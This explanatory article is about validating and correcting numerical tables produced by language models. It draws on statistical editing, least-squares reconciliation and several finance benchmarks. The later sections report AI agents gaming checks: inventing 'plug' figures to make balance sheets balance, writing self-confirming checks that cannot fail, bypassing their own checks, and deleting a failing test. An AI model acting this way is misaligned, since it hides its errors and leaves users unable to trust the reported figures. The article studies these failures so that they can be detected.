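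Shared errors are also common in other tasks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on exam questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote did not always select it.

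These tests offered only a few wrong options, so models may agree on a wrong answer less often when they copy figures from a page. But a broken digit or an ambiguous heading can mislead every reader, as the Minnesota 42 misled both a typist and a machine.

Choosing the most consistent model isn't a safe solution either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write something that met a requirement, then judge whether it did. The models whose judgments agreed most with their own output were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. Within a single model, however, consistency on a topic did not predict mistakes on that topic.

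### Disagreement as a warning

If two answers to the same question give different figures, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that a figure is right, because both answers may share the same error.

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such disagreements more likely by asking each question in two ways. They gave nine models 1,433 multi-step questions, both directly and as a series of smaller questions. For example, they asked which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. In the smaller questions, they asked who the founding members were, what their capitals are and which of those is furthest north.

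On the hardest set of questions, GPT-5.1's two answers agreed 65% of the time. The reported figures imply that its direct answer was right about 70% of the time when the two agreed and only 24% of the time when they differed. Treating disagreement as a sign of error would therefore catch about 58% of the wrong direct answers and wrongly flag about 16% of the right ones. On another set, it would catch only 40% of the wrong answers, because the model often reached the same wrong answer by both routes.

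Breaking the question into smaller ones caught more errors than repeating the direct question. Madhwal and colleagues also sampled seven direct answers and flagged a question unless at least four agreed. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, this caught 46% of the errors on the hardest set, while the smaller questions caught 91%. Repeating the direct question worked best when they required six or all seven answers to agree. A bare majority is therefore a poor test of whether to trust an answer, though it is a reasonable way to choose one.

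A disagreement doesn't reveal the right answer. In 67% of the disagreements that Madhwal and colleagues classified for the strongest models, both answers were wrong.

Asking for figures in separate conversations can also make a sum informative again when a model writes from memory. In the earlier example of births in three regions, the model gave 212, 148 and 96, then added them to get a total of 456. If the reader instead asks for each region and for the total in four separate conversations, the model cannot add up its earlier answers. If it gives the true total of 449, the regional figures add up to 7 more than that, which reveals the error. The test still misses the error if all four figures come from the same wrong year.

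### What each test catches in a table

When a model copies a printed table several times, the sums and the repeated copies often respond to different mistakes:

| What happens | Sum | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads a broken 42 as 12 every time | Fails | Agree |
| The model swaps two parts in one copy out of five | Holds | Disagree |
| The page has a misprinted total, which the model copies | Fails | Agree |
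| The model uses the wrong year's column every time | Holds | Agree |

More copies should help if the discrepancy changes from copy to copy, because the errors are then probably random. If every copy has the same discrepancy, more copies won't help, and the reader should look at the page instead. Checking sums and comparing copies both miss an error that satisfies every sum and recurs in every copy, such as the one in the bottom row.

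Comparing repeated copies also checks figures that appear in no rule, like those the coded rules missed in *FinVerBench*. An agency that extracts single numbers has no sums to check. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a system that extracts results from published studies several times. It labels a number high confidence only if every attempt gives exactly the same value, the source clearly refers to the right group of people, and the number needed no calculation. The second condition guards against a number that is the same in every attempt but belongs to a different group.

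### Averages and medians

Someone who has several versions of a table needs to turn them into one. Averaging each cell preserves the sums, but taking the median of each cell may not. Model B's three answers show the difference:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total | Parts add up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Answer 2 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Answer 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean of each cell | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
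| Median of each cell | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

The means must add up because the discrepancy in the averaged table is the average of the three answers' discrepancies, which are all zero. Similarly, the means satisfy a limit such as profit ≤ 0.5 × turnover if every answer does. The medians need not add up, because each cell's median can come from a different answer.

Averaging repeated answers works better when a model estimates figures from memory than when it copies them from a page. If one copy has 42 in a cell and another has 12, the mean is 27, which isn't on the page. One answer in the wrong unit can also ruin a mean. Leaving out that whole answer doesn't stop the averaged table from adding up, but leaving out only its strangest cells can. When answers differ as widely as Model B's, an average that adds up is no evidence that the model has learned the figures.

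### Voting on cells or on whole tables

Voting makes more sense than averaging for repeated copies of a table. The reader can take the most common value in each cell or the most common complete table. The reader can also keep only the copies that pass the rules, which is similar to the best-of-three selection that Tumpati and colleagues tried on bookkeeping.

Suppose that a table has fifty figures, that the model copies each correctly 98% of the time, and that errors are independent and never coincide. With five copies, the chance of ending up with an entirely correct table is:

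| Method | Chance that every figure is right |
|---|---|
| Use a single copy | 36% |
| Take the most common whole table | 60% |
| Keep a copy that passes, if the rules catch every wrong copy | 90% |
| Vote on each cell | 99.996% |

Voting on whole tables does poorly because at least two of the five copies must be perfect for the right table to win. Keeping a copy that passes the rule checks requires only one perfect copy. Voting on each cell can work with no perfect copy, because the copies can have errors in different places. The advantage of voting on cells shrinks when errors come in blocks, such as a shifted row or a column from another year.

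Voting on cells can also break a sum that held in every copy:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Copy 2 | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Copy 3 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Vote on each cell | 10 | 20 | 35 |

This would happen if the model misread one part in each of the last two copies and calculated the total instead of copying it. The vote gets both parts right, but the total is 5 too high. The failed sum reveals a problem that no single copy showed.

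The rules have an advantage over any vote because they can favour a minority answer. Suppose four copies of the firm's cost table have 12 for transport and one has 42. A vote gives 12, but only 42 makes the parts add up to the printed 610. The vote among 15 models on Colombian law had no such test to identify the one right answer. Matching the printed total is strong evidence for 42 if the model read that figure from the page, but much weaker evidence if the model calculated it to fit the total. The evidence also weakens as the reader draws more copies, because a wrong one will eventually add up by accident.

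Discarding every copy that fails the rules can leave only an inaccurate copy when the page itself contains a mistake. In the earlier example of a report that misprints a total of 250 as 260, four copies may reproduce the page exactly while a fifth changes the total to 250. The four faithful copies would then be discarded and the altered one kept. It is safer to vote on each cell first, which gives 260, then apply the rules to the result and check the page wherever they fail.

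## How should a table that breaks the rules be corrected?

The safest way to correct a table is to check its source. An agency can telephone the firm or look up its tax return, and the reader of a model's table can look at the original page. When that costs too much or the source no longer exists, an agency can either replace the figures that seem wrong with estimates (imputation) or adjust all the figures slightly until they satisfy the rules.

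Suppose that a table gives three parts as 120, 80 and 50 and their total as 260, and that the true total is 250. The three options might produce:

| Option | Parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the source | 120, 80, 50 | 250 |
| Reject the second part and impute it | 120, 90, 50 | 260 |
| Adjust every figure by the same amount | 122.5, 82.5, 52.5 | 257.5 |

All three tables add up, but only the top one is right.

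### Imputation

If a balance rule contains only one rejected figure, the agency can calculate it from the others. Here the second part must be 260 − 120 − 50 = 90. If a rule contains several rejected figures, the agency has to estimate them. De Waal and colleagues describe two common methods. Regression predicts a figure from other information, such as the firm's return for the previous year. A donor method copies the figure from a similar record that satisfies the rules.

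These estimates may not be consistent. Suppose that the total of 250 and the first part of 120 are reliable, and that the agency estimates the other two parts at 90 and 50. Those two add up to 140, but the total leaves only 130 for them. The agency then makes the smallest adjustment that satisfies every rule, for example by taking 5 off each.

Kim and colleagues avoid this extra step with a statistical model that can produce only consistent records. It draws values for the parts, adds them up to get the totals, and allows only combinations that also satisfy the bounds. It produces several corrected versions of the data, and the differences among them show how uncertain the corrections are, which a single imputed figure cannot do.

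Calculating a missing figure from a printed total can hide a misreading elsewhere in the column, even though it looks safer than estimating the figure. In a column of votes from Polk County, Iowa, in 1916, one figure was illegible. The other 75 added up to 12,354 and the printed total was 12,621, so the missing figure should have been 267. Zhou and Snyder left the cell blank. If the model had misread any of the other 75 figures, the 267 would be wrong by the same amount and the column would still add up. At the error rate they found in Wisconsin, the chance of at least one such misreading is about 8%.

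If a missing cell is filled with whatever figure makes the column add up to its total, a misreading elsewhere in the column usually makes the filled cell wrong too. Zhou and Snyder prove that a column of ordinary length repaired this way has nearly twice the error rate of an unchecked one. They also tried filling missing cells with the figures for another candidate of the same party. In one volume, this cut the number of columns that added up from 771 to 534, because many voters had split their votes between parties.

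### Selective editing

Going back to the source for every record is expensive. Kim and colleagues cite Granquist and Kovar's (1997) estimate that statistical agencies spent 40% of their business survey budgets on finding and correcting errors, and a 2009 figure of 32.6% for Statistics Sweden. Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025) at Statistics Spain put the figure at up to 20% of production resources in *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*.

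*The New View on Editing* (Granquist, 1997) reports that numerous evaluations found this work improved quality too little to justify the cost. *An overview of statistical data editing* (De Waal, 2008) gives two reasons. Small random errors in individual returns tend to cancel in a national total, and a total estimated from a sample is uncertain even if every return is correct. Statistics Canada uses the term over-editing for further work that has a negligible effect on the final estimates. It can also do harm, because staff may start to replace unlikely but correct figures, which De Waal calls "creative editing".

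Selective editing sends people only the records whose likely error would most affect the published result. A simple score for one figure is

s = w × |y − ŷ|

Here y is the reported figure and ŷ is the figure that the agency expected, perhaps from last year's return. The weight w is the number of firms in the population that the surveyed firm represents. Three firms might score as follows:

| Firm | Reported | Expected | Weight | Score |
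|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,200 | 5,000 | 1 | 200 |
| B | 900 | 300 | 1 | 600 |
| C | 40 | 10 | 50 | 1,500 |

Firm C's figure is only 30 more than expected, but the firm represents 50 others of its kind, so the difference adds 1,500 to the national estimate. Staff should check it before the other two.

A record with many figures has a score for each one. The agency puts these scores on a common scale, then adds them up or takes the largest to get one score for the record. To choose a cut-off, it can use an earlier survey that staff corrected in full. It ranks the records from that survey by score and calculates how far off the published totals would have been if staff had corrected only the top 5%, the top 10% and so on.

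Barragán and colleagues replace the difference |y − ŷ| with the expected size of the error, which a program can estimate from past returns and their corrections. For answers that are categories, this becomes the probability of an error. They used this probability to choose which people's social class records staff should check in the Spanish part of a European health survey.

The scores don't show how much error remains in the records that nobody checks, so *Probability-Sampling Approach to Editing* proposes also checking a random sample of records. A reader can similarly use a random sample of the tables that pass the rules to estimate the errors in them.

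Someone with a thousand tables from a model can rank them in the same way, weighting each figure by its influence on the result they want, such as a national average. If there are no expected figures, the discrepancy can replace |y − ŷ|. De Waal describes this variant but cites a study in which it did worse than scores based on expected figures. The variant also gives a score of zero to a table copied entirely from the wrong year, because such a table breaks no rules.

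### Least-squares adjustment

National accounts pose a different problem, because no source contains the correct figures. Statisticians estimate the size of an economy from people's incomes and again from their spending. The two results should be equal, but in practice they differ, and probably every figure is slightly wrong. *The Precision of National Income Estimates* (Stone, Champernowne and Meade, 1942) introduced a method for such cases that spreads the discrepancy over all the figures and changes the less reliable ones more.

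Let yᵢ be a reported figure, zᵢ its adjusted value and vᵢ its variance, the average squared error that the statistician expects in it. The method chooses the adjusted figures that minimize

(z₁ − y₁)² ÷ v₁ + … + (zₙ − yₙ)² ÷ vₙ

while satisfying every balance rule. Dividing by vᵢ makes it cheap to change an unreliable figure and costly to change a reliable one.

With a single total, the rule is a₁z₁ + … + aₙzₙ = 0, where aᵢ is 1 for a part and −1 for the total. The reported figures miss it by the discrepancy d = a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ. The usual way to minimize a quantity under a condition is to add the condition multiplied by an unknown number, here 2λ, and set the derivative for each figure to zero. This gives

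zᵢ = yᵢ − λvᵢaᵢ

Putting these values into the rule gives d − λ(v₁ + … + vₙ) = 0, because every aᵢ² is 1. Solving for λ,

zᵢ = yᵢ − aᵢ × d × vᵢ ÷ (v₁ + … + vₙ)

The correction therefore changes each figure by a share of the discrepancy equal to that figure's share of the total variance. In the example, the discrepancy d is 250 − 260 = −10. With equal variances, each figure changes by a quarter of the discrepancy, so each part rises by 2.5 and the total falls by 2.5.

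For several rules at once, Egginton (1990), in *A Monte Carlo study of alternative approaches to balancing the national accounts*, gives the solution in the matrix notation used earlier:

z = y − VAᵀ(AVAᵀ)⁻¹Ay

The matrix V has the variances on its diagonal, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Ay lists the discrepancies, and the matrices in front of it distribute them over the figures.

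### What the adjustment guarantees

If the true total was 250, the adjustment changes the errors as follows:

| | Reported | Adjusted | True | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 120 | 122.5 | 120 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Part 2 | 80 | 82.5 | 80 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Part 3 | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 260 | 257.5 | 250 | 10 | 7.5 |

The sum of the squared errors falls from 100 to 75. Geometry explains why. If each possible table is a point in space, the tables that satisfy the balance rules form a flat surface. With equal variances, the method moves the reported table straight to the nearest point on that surface. The true table lies on the surface too, so the three points form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

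squared error before = squared error after + squared size of the adjustment

In the example, the total squared error of 100 splits into the 75 that remains after the adjustment and 25, which is the sum of the squares of the four changes of 2.5. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) splits the errors of forecasts in the same way. So if the true figures obey the rules, the adjustment always reduces the total squared error of an inconsistent table, wherever the mistakes are.

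Equal adjustment doesn't bring every figure closer to the truth. In the example, it makes three correct figures wrong and leaves the total off by 7.5. It can also push a figure past a bound such as zero. If the parts are 120, 80 and 1 and the total is 190, it turns the 1 into −1.75.

With unequal variances, the guarantee covers only the weighted error, in which each squared error counts in proportion to 1 ÷ vᵢ. The plain squared error can rise if the statistician trusts the wrong figure:

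| Variance of each part | Variance of the total | Adjusted table | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 122.5 + 82.5 + 52.5 = 257.5 | 75 |
| 1 | 97 | 120.1 + 80.1 + 50.1 = 250.3 | 0.12 |
| 33 | 1 | 123.3 + 83.3 + 53.3 = 259.9 | 131 |

The middle row is almost perfect because the statistician correctly suspected that the total was wrong. In the bottom row, the statistician trusted the total, and the result is worse than making no adjustment.

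Good variances are hard to obtain. British statisticians long relied on published judgments that put each series' margin of error at under 3%, 3% to 10%, or over 10%. Egginton compared such judgments with two ways of estimating V from the data. He built a simplified set of national accounts with known true values, added errors, balanced the result and repeated this 500 times. When the errors were purely random, the balanced figures based on judgment were right on average, but those from the other two methods were not. When the errors also included bias, which doesn't average out over repeated trials, the averages from all three methods usually differed from the true values. Nobody could have detected this without knowing the true values, because every balanced set of accounts added up.

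Forecasters use the same method and call it reconciliation. When a chain of shops forecasts sales separately for each shop and for the whole chain, the shop forecasts seldom add up to the chain's. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) adjusts such forecasts with the formula above. The guarantee depends on the surface being flat, so it can fail for a rule such as turnover = price × quantity. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) found that even in its worst simulated cases, adjustment improved the forecasts about 80% to 90% of the time. In *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025) prove an equivalent guarantee for surfaces that always curve in the same direction.

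The method suits forecasts because all of them are somewhat wrong. Many of the figures that a model recalls from memory are also somewhat wrong if the reader asks for each one separately. Both this method and averaging repeated copies are less suitable for a table copied from a page, where it is better to find the wrong figure.

### Feeding the discrepancy back to the model

A program can tell the model where the figures fail to match and ask for a new version, instead of changing the figures itself. FinBalance, a bookkeeping test by Tumpati and colleagues (June 2026), measures how well this works. The test has 710 records, each a bundle of documents from an imaginary business. The documents agree in 480 records, and the other 230 contain a planted contradiction, such as a firm charging no tax because of a tax exemption certificate that has expired.

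Each record gives the model the documents, the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. The model must write the bookkeeping entries, cite the documents behind each entry and produce a closing balance sheet. If the documents contradict each other, it should name the type of contradiction and leave the balance sheet empty.

Tumpati and colleagues scored both the balance sheet that the model reported and the one that a program calculated from its entries. Here are the results for the 480 records without contradictions:

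| Model | Reported balance sheet right | Calculated balance sheet right | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

GPT-5's two scores are almost identical, but fewer than half of its balance sheets were right. It mostly added correctly, so the remaining mistakes were in the entries, and comparing the entries with the balance sheet cannot reveal those. Grok's scores are also close, but it left out more than half of the entries. Newer models had overtaken both by late 2026, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so current models would probably score higher. A newer model's balance sheet would still be wrong if it matched incomplete entries.

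For the feedback experiment, Tumpati and colleagues used a smaller set of 143 records, 23 of which contained contradictions. The program compared the reported balance sheet with the calculated one, section by section. A typical message would list the model's reported current assets of $48,500, the $51,300 calculated from its entries, and the difference of −$2,800. The messages gave only figures derived from the model's own entries, not the correct answers, and the model had one chance to revise.

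This round raised the share of correct reported balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5. A second round added little, raising Gemini's gain from 32.5 points to 35.8.

Choosing among several new answers corrected far fewer balance sheets than giving the model feedback. Tumpati and colleagues took 45 records in which Gemini's entries implied the right balance sheet but the one it reported was wrong. They generated three new answers for each record and had a program choose one using the balance sheet calculated from the entries. This corrected 13 of the 45 (28.9%), while one round of feedback corrected 38 (84.4%).

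The comparison makes feedback look more effective than it is, because the message in these 45 cases contained the right totals and the model only had to copy them. A program that replaced the reported balance sheet with the calculated one would have got all 45 right. Across the 480 records, that replacement would have raised Gemini's score by 31 points, about as much as feedback did on the smaller set, without querying the model again.

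Feedback also made the models worse at recognizing contradictory documents. The share of contradictions they identified correctly fell by 13 percentage points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku. There were only 23 such records, so these are net losses of 3, 4 and 12 records, and Gemini's could be due to chance. Tumpati and colleagues think that a message about mismatched totals pushes the model to make the figures agree, when it should report that the documents disagree. Asking about contradictions in a separate conversation might avoid this, but they did not test it.

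Feedback about totals also cannot correct citations to the wrong documents. In the smaller set, 52% of Gemini's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this share by only 1.4 points.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

In FinBalance, the program could calculate exactly what each section of the balance sheet should be. A failed sum in a copied table gives less information, since the model still has to work out which figure is wrong. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, tested this harder task in a simulated road network, where they altered the number of trips between places or the capacity of roads. They showed eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, how the traffic on each road differed from what it should have been, and asked them to propose a repair.

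Of 55 repairs, 43 (78.2%) got the kind of fault and its direction right, but only 12 (21.8%) removed at least 90% of the discrepancy that exactly reversing the fault would have removed. In one case, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 chose the same 161 pairs of places to correct. Astra multiplied the trips by 1.62 and repaired the fault completely, while Kimi K3 doubled them, which was too much.

Ye and Hu also had three models repair a database of about 600,000 transactions from summary reports. The models chose the wrong rows in 33 of 108 repairs. Their success depended heavily on how the reports grouped the figures. When one report isolated the group of rows that contained the fault, the median repair was complete. When a report by time period replaced it, the median repair removed only 51% as much of the discrepancy as an exact reversal of the fault would have. A program that sends discrepancies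 back to a model should therefore report them for the table's smallest subtotals.

A calculation outside the model has to find the discrepancies. Tumpati and colleagues found that telling Gemini to check its own work changed its score by at most 2.5 points. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), which describes ways to combine language models with coded rules, also distinguishes outside checks from self-criticism. It cites a 2024 study in which Huang and colleagues traced the apparent gains from self-criticism to signaling the model to stop once its answer was right, which requires an answer key.

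### Four corrections of one misreading

Suppose that a page prints 120 + 80 + 50 = 250 and that the model misreads 80 as 86. Here is what several methods would do:

| Method | Corrected table | Wrong figures |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page again | 120 + 80 + 50 = 250 | 0 |
| Tell the model that the parts are 6 too high | Depends on which figure the model changes | 0 if it finds the misreading, otherwise at least 2 |
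| Calculate the total in code | 120 + 86 + 50 = 256 | 2 |
| Let the model write only a total that fits | 120 + 86 + 50 = 256 | 2 |

**Reading the page again** is the only method here that brings in new evidence. Zhou and Snyder had a model read each column twice, without showing it the earlier result. Where the two readings differed, the model read the cell again at five to eight times the size, along with the neighbouring cells. For columns that still didn't add up, they began with the tests that took the least work. In one Wisconsin county, for example, a candidate had 77 votes in the city of Oshkosh alone, but the printed county total was 64. A candidate can't get more votes in a city than in the whole county, so once a magnified reading had confirmed the 77, the total had to be wrong.

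The log for the Wisconsin books has 174 entries. Only 16 record a correction, 15 to cells and one to a total. In 118 cases, two readings confirmed every figure and the mistake was in the book. The rest were mostly disagreements between readings and unresolved cases. If a program had prompted the model to revise each of those 118 columns until it added up, every revision would have changed at least one correctly copied figure.

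**Calculating totals in code** is the best choice when the model is supposed to do the adding, as in FinBalance. *DenTab* (2026) applies it to questions about images of dental cost estimates. The model writes a short program, and an interpreter runs it with exact decimal arithmetic. If the program fails to run, the model receives the error message and writes a new program. This fixes references to columns that don't exist, but not references to the wrong column.

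When the page has a printed total, replacing it with a calculated one discards evidence. De Waal mentions a correction rule that some agencies might write, which treats the total as wrong whenever the parts don't add up to it. That rule would have done badly on Zhou and Snyder's data. Official returns were available for 35 of the 118 columns where the book itself was wrong, and the printed total was right in all 35. In a long column, a misprint is more likely to be in one of the many figures above the total than in the total itself.

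**Building the rules into generation** prevents the model from producing an inconsistent table. A language model writes a table a few characters at a time, so a program can block any continuation that would break a rule. Zhou and Snyder mention work by Dewulf and colleagues that uses symbolic rules both in this way and in training.

The drawback for a copied table is that the last figure is changed to fit any earlier mistake. If the total comes last, the misread 86 makes it 256 instead of 250. If the model has already written the total of 250, the last part has to be 44. Either way, the table has two wrong figures, and an arithmetic check can't detect them because the parts still add up to the total. This matters much less for synthetic data, because an imaginary firm has no true figures, so the figures in its table only have to be possible.

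### Testing a corrected table

Every complete table in the comparison adds up, including those with two wrong figures. If someone uses a rule to choose a correction, the corrected table will satisfy that rule even if the correction is wrong.

Suppose a sum holds in 95% of correct tables and 10% of wrong ones. Before any correction, passing this check multiplies the odds that a table is correct by 95 ÷ 10, or 9.5. If a program then changes each failing table until the sum holds, every table passes, so a pass no longer provides any information about whether the table is correct.

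Survey agencies have had this problem with electronic questionnaires. De Waal notes that a form can reject inconsistent answers or calculate totals automatically, so the returns break fewer rules and look more accurate than paper ones. They may not be more accurate, because people can be less careful when the form calculates the totals.

A rule can still test a corrected table if the correction comes from a source other than the rule. Zhou and Snyder accept a new value for a cell only if it comes from a magnified reading of the page, and then use the sum to decide whether to release the column. They rejected one proposed correction that failed this test. If the model has access to the value that would make the sum hold, the new reading is weaker evidence, because the model may interpret a blurred digit to match that value or insert the value without reading it from the page. Repeated attempts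 also weaken the evidence. If each wrong reading independently has a 5% chance of fitting the sum by accident, the chance that at least one of ten fits is about 40%.

Another solution is to correct the table with some rules and test it with others. In a further experiment with the road network, Ye and Hu split 76 traffic counts in half, used one half to obtain and choose repairs, and measured the chosen repair on the other half. On average, two kinds of proposal from the same models achieved 3% and 51% of the improvement from an exact reversal. Choosing the better proposal in each pair raised this to 58%. Also trying the records chosen in one proposal with the change in values from the other raised it to 62%. These percentages are a fair measure of the repairs because the second half of the counts was not used to choose them.

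If a table has totals in both directions, the reader could likewise correct it with the row sums and test the correction with the column sums. The rules used for testing must not follow from the rules used for correcting. In the small two-way table from earlier, any five of the six rules imply the sixth, so a correction that satisfies five will always pass the sixth. If a table has only one total, no rule is left for testing, and the reader can check the correction only against the page or another outside source.

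It is still useful to know which rules a table broke after it has been corrected. Statistics Canada looks at how often records fail its rules, and how much the corrections change them, to judge the quality of a survey and improve it. Someone who corrects a model's tables should therefore keep the original figures and their pass rate, and mark each changed figure with the reason for the change.

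## Do models invent figures to satisfy the rules?

Sometimes they do. Accountants use the word plug for a figure that has no support in the evidence and is there only to make a balance rule hold. Suppose that a model copies a balance sheet and misreads receivables of 40 as 30:

| | Source | First draft | With a plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Receivables | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Equipment | 110 | 110 | 110 |
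| Other assets | none | none | 10 |
| Total assets | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Liabilities plus equity | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Assets in the draft are 10 short of liabilities plus equity, so the reader knows to look for a mistake. Once the model adds "other assets" of 10, every rule holds and the table no longer shows any sign of the misreading. Real accounts often have a line for other assets, so the new line doesn't look odd. If the mistake had been on the other side, with liabilities plus equity really 190, the new line would also have made a correct total for assets wrong.

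### Balancing items that are not plugs

Some legitimate figures also exist to make a forecast fit together. A firm that expects to run short of cash will borrow, and its forecast has to include the loan. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) includes a task of this kind, about a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. The company has a credit line of up to $2 billion, which it draws on only when its cash would fall below $300 million and repays before paying other debts early. If the forecast leaves $250 million in cash before borrowing, the loan is $50 million.

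The size of that loan depends on the cash forecast, whereas the size of a plug depends on the discrepancy. Someone who has the spreadsheet and its formulas can test which kind of figure it contains by adding 10 to last year's equipment and changing nothing else. Last year's balance sheet will then be out by 10, and in a sound forecast so will every later year's. If the later years still balance, some line is absorbing the difference.

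### Plugs in expert-graded spreadsheets

FrontierFinance, released in April 2026, has 25 tasks of five kinds, such as forecasting a company's accounts or valuing a merger. An agent (a model that uses tools over many steps) has to find the company's filings and build the whole spreadsheet. Finance professionals did ten of the tasks, taking an average of 18 hours per task. A finance analyst supervised the trained annotators with finance degrees who graded the agents' versions of those ten, and a finance expert graded the professionals' versions. The professionals averaged 77.2%, GPT-5.4 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 61.8%.

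The graders found that the two agents often balanced their sheets with "implausible, fabricated values merely to satisfy the balancing criteria". In several cases the agents also built checks into the spreadsheet and then bypassed them or made them ineffective. Krumdick and colleagues give no count, and the graders saw only twenty workbooks by agents, so the finding shows that agents invent figures to make sheets balance, but not how frequently.

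The agents had the grading rubric, so they knew that a balanced sheet would earn marks. The professionals had it too, but the weaknesses reported in their work were different, mainly simplistic forecasts such as costs fixed at a percentage of sales.

AccountingBench, which the company Penrose published in July 2025, describes a variant in which models closed gaps between their books and the bank balance with real but unrelated transactions. The models tested are now old, but the variant is still worth knowing about because an unrelated transaction has a document behind it, so it is harder to recognize than an invented "other assets" line.

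### A test for balance and a test for plugs

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, tested the two things separately. Their benchmark, GAUGE, gives an agent three years of a company's accounts and asks for a five-year forecast and a valuation. A program checks whether assets match liabilities plus equity to within 0.1% in every forecast year. A workbook that fails cannot score more than 40 out of 100, however good the rest is. These are the results for five of the 24 agents, counting only completed workbooks:

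| Agent | Failed the balance test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8% | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 49.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40% | 46.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60% | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 28.7 |

Whether a workbook balances is a poor guide to its quality here. None of Qwen's 16 completed workbooks failed the balance test, but 69% contained unresolved circular formulas. Senior analysts who did the same tasks scored 88.3, even though they broke at least one of GAUGE's eight hard rules in 17% of attempts. Claude Fable 5 did so in 10%.

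A sheet with a plug passes the balance test, so GAUGE has a second test for plugs. Claude Opus 4.8 reads the workbook and votes five times. The workbook fails if a meaningless "other" line absorbs the error, passes if the remainder flows to cash or a credit line, and earns full marks if it also documents how that line works. The judge is fallible and agreed with a panel of experts in 86.7% of 460 cases across all the items it graded. In FrontierFinance, a different model consistently scored agents' work higher than people did, even with a detailed rubric.

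Lu and colleagues told the agents about both rules, asking for sheets that balance every period with "no plug to 'other'". But the penalties for breaking them are very different. The plug test is one of two balance-sheet items, in one of five groups, in one of five equal parts of the 100-point score. When every item applies, failing it lowers the score by at most 100 ÷ 2 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = 2 points.

DeepSeek V4 Flash's forecast for the phone company Verizon shows how leaving a discrepancy visible can lower a score much more than inventing a figure to hide it. Assets fell short by $83 billion in the first forecast year and $96 billion in the fifth, more than a fifth of total assets. The workbook's page of checks displayed "FAIL" five times, and the agent delivered the workbook anyway. Nearly everything else passed, but the cap reduced the score from 69.6 to 40. An invented "other assets" line for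 the missing amount would have removed the cap, and the score would have been close to 70 even if the judge had caught it.

For a reader, the workbook with five visible failures is the more useful of the two.

### Checks that cannot fail

An agent that writes its own checks can also make them pass without changing any figure. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports this for newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The paper's benchmark, MBABench-2.0 (October 2026), has 101 tasks in which an agent builds a financial spreadsheet from scratch. The best of 20 agents, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, met the benchmark's standard on only 16% of the tasks.

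In one task, that agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years. It then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents often build checks from their own calculations in this way.

Other checks broke without a visible warning. Many workbooks have a single cell that summarizes all the checks. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, that cell displayed "OK" unless a check displayed "FAIL". A check with a broken formula displayed an error code instead, so the summary still displayed "OK". Similar faults appeared in dozens of workbooks by several agents. A safer formula counts the checks that display "PASS" and compares that count with the expected number of checks.

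Sometimes the agent removes the check. In GAUGE, MiniMax M3 wrote a test to confirm that the rows of its forecast for the manufacturer Emerson agreed. When the test failed, the agent deleted it instead of resolving the problem, and a wrong constant stayed in the workbook.

These cases are different from a plug, but in both the reader sees a check that would have passed whatever errors the table contained. Useful checks were often available. In another MBABench task, the share of customers using a product grew past 100%, which made the estimated market about fifty times too large. Checking that the share never exceeded 100% would have caught the error.

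### Forced figures and wrong sums

A table can be consistent but wrong without the model having forced any figure, because a total calculated from misread parts also matches their sum. A figure is forced only if a different discrepancy would have led the model to write a different figure. Suppose that a model copies the printed total in 120 + 80 + 50 = 250 but misreads the 80 as 86. If it then finds that its parts add up to 6 too much and lowers the 50 to 44 to compensate, the 44 is forced.

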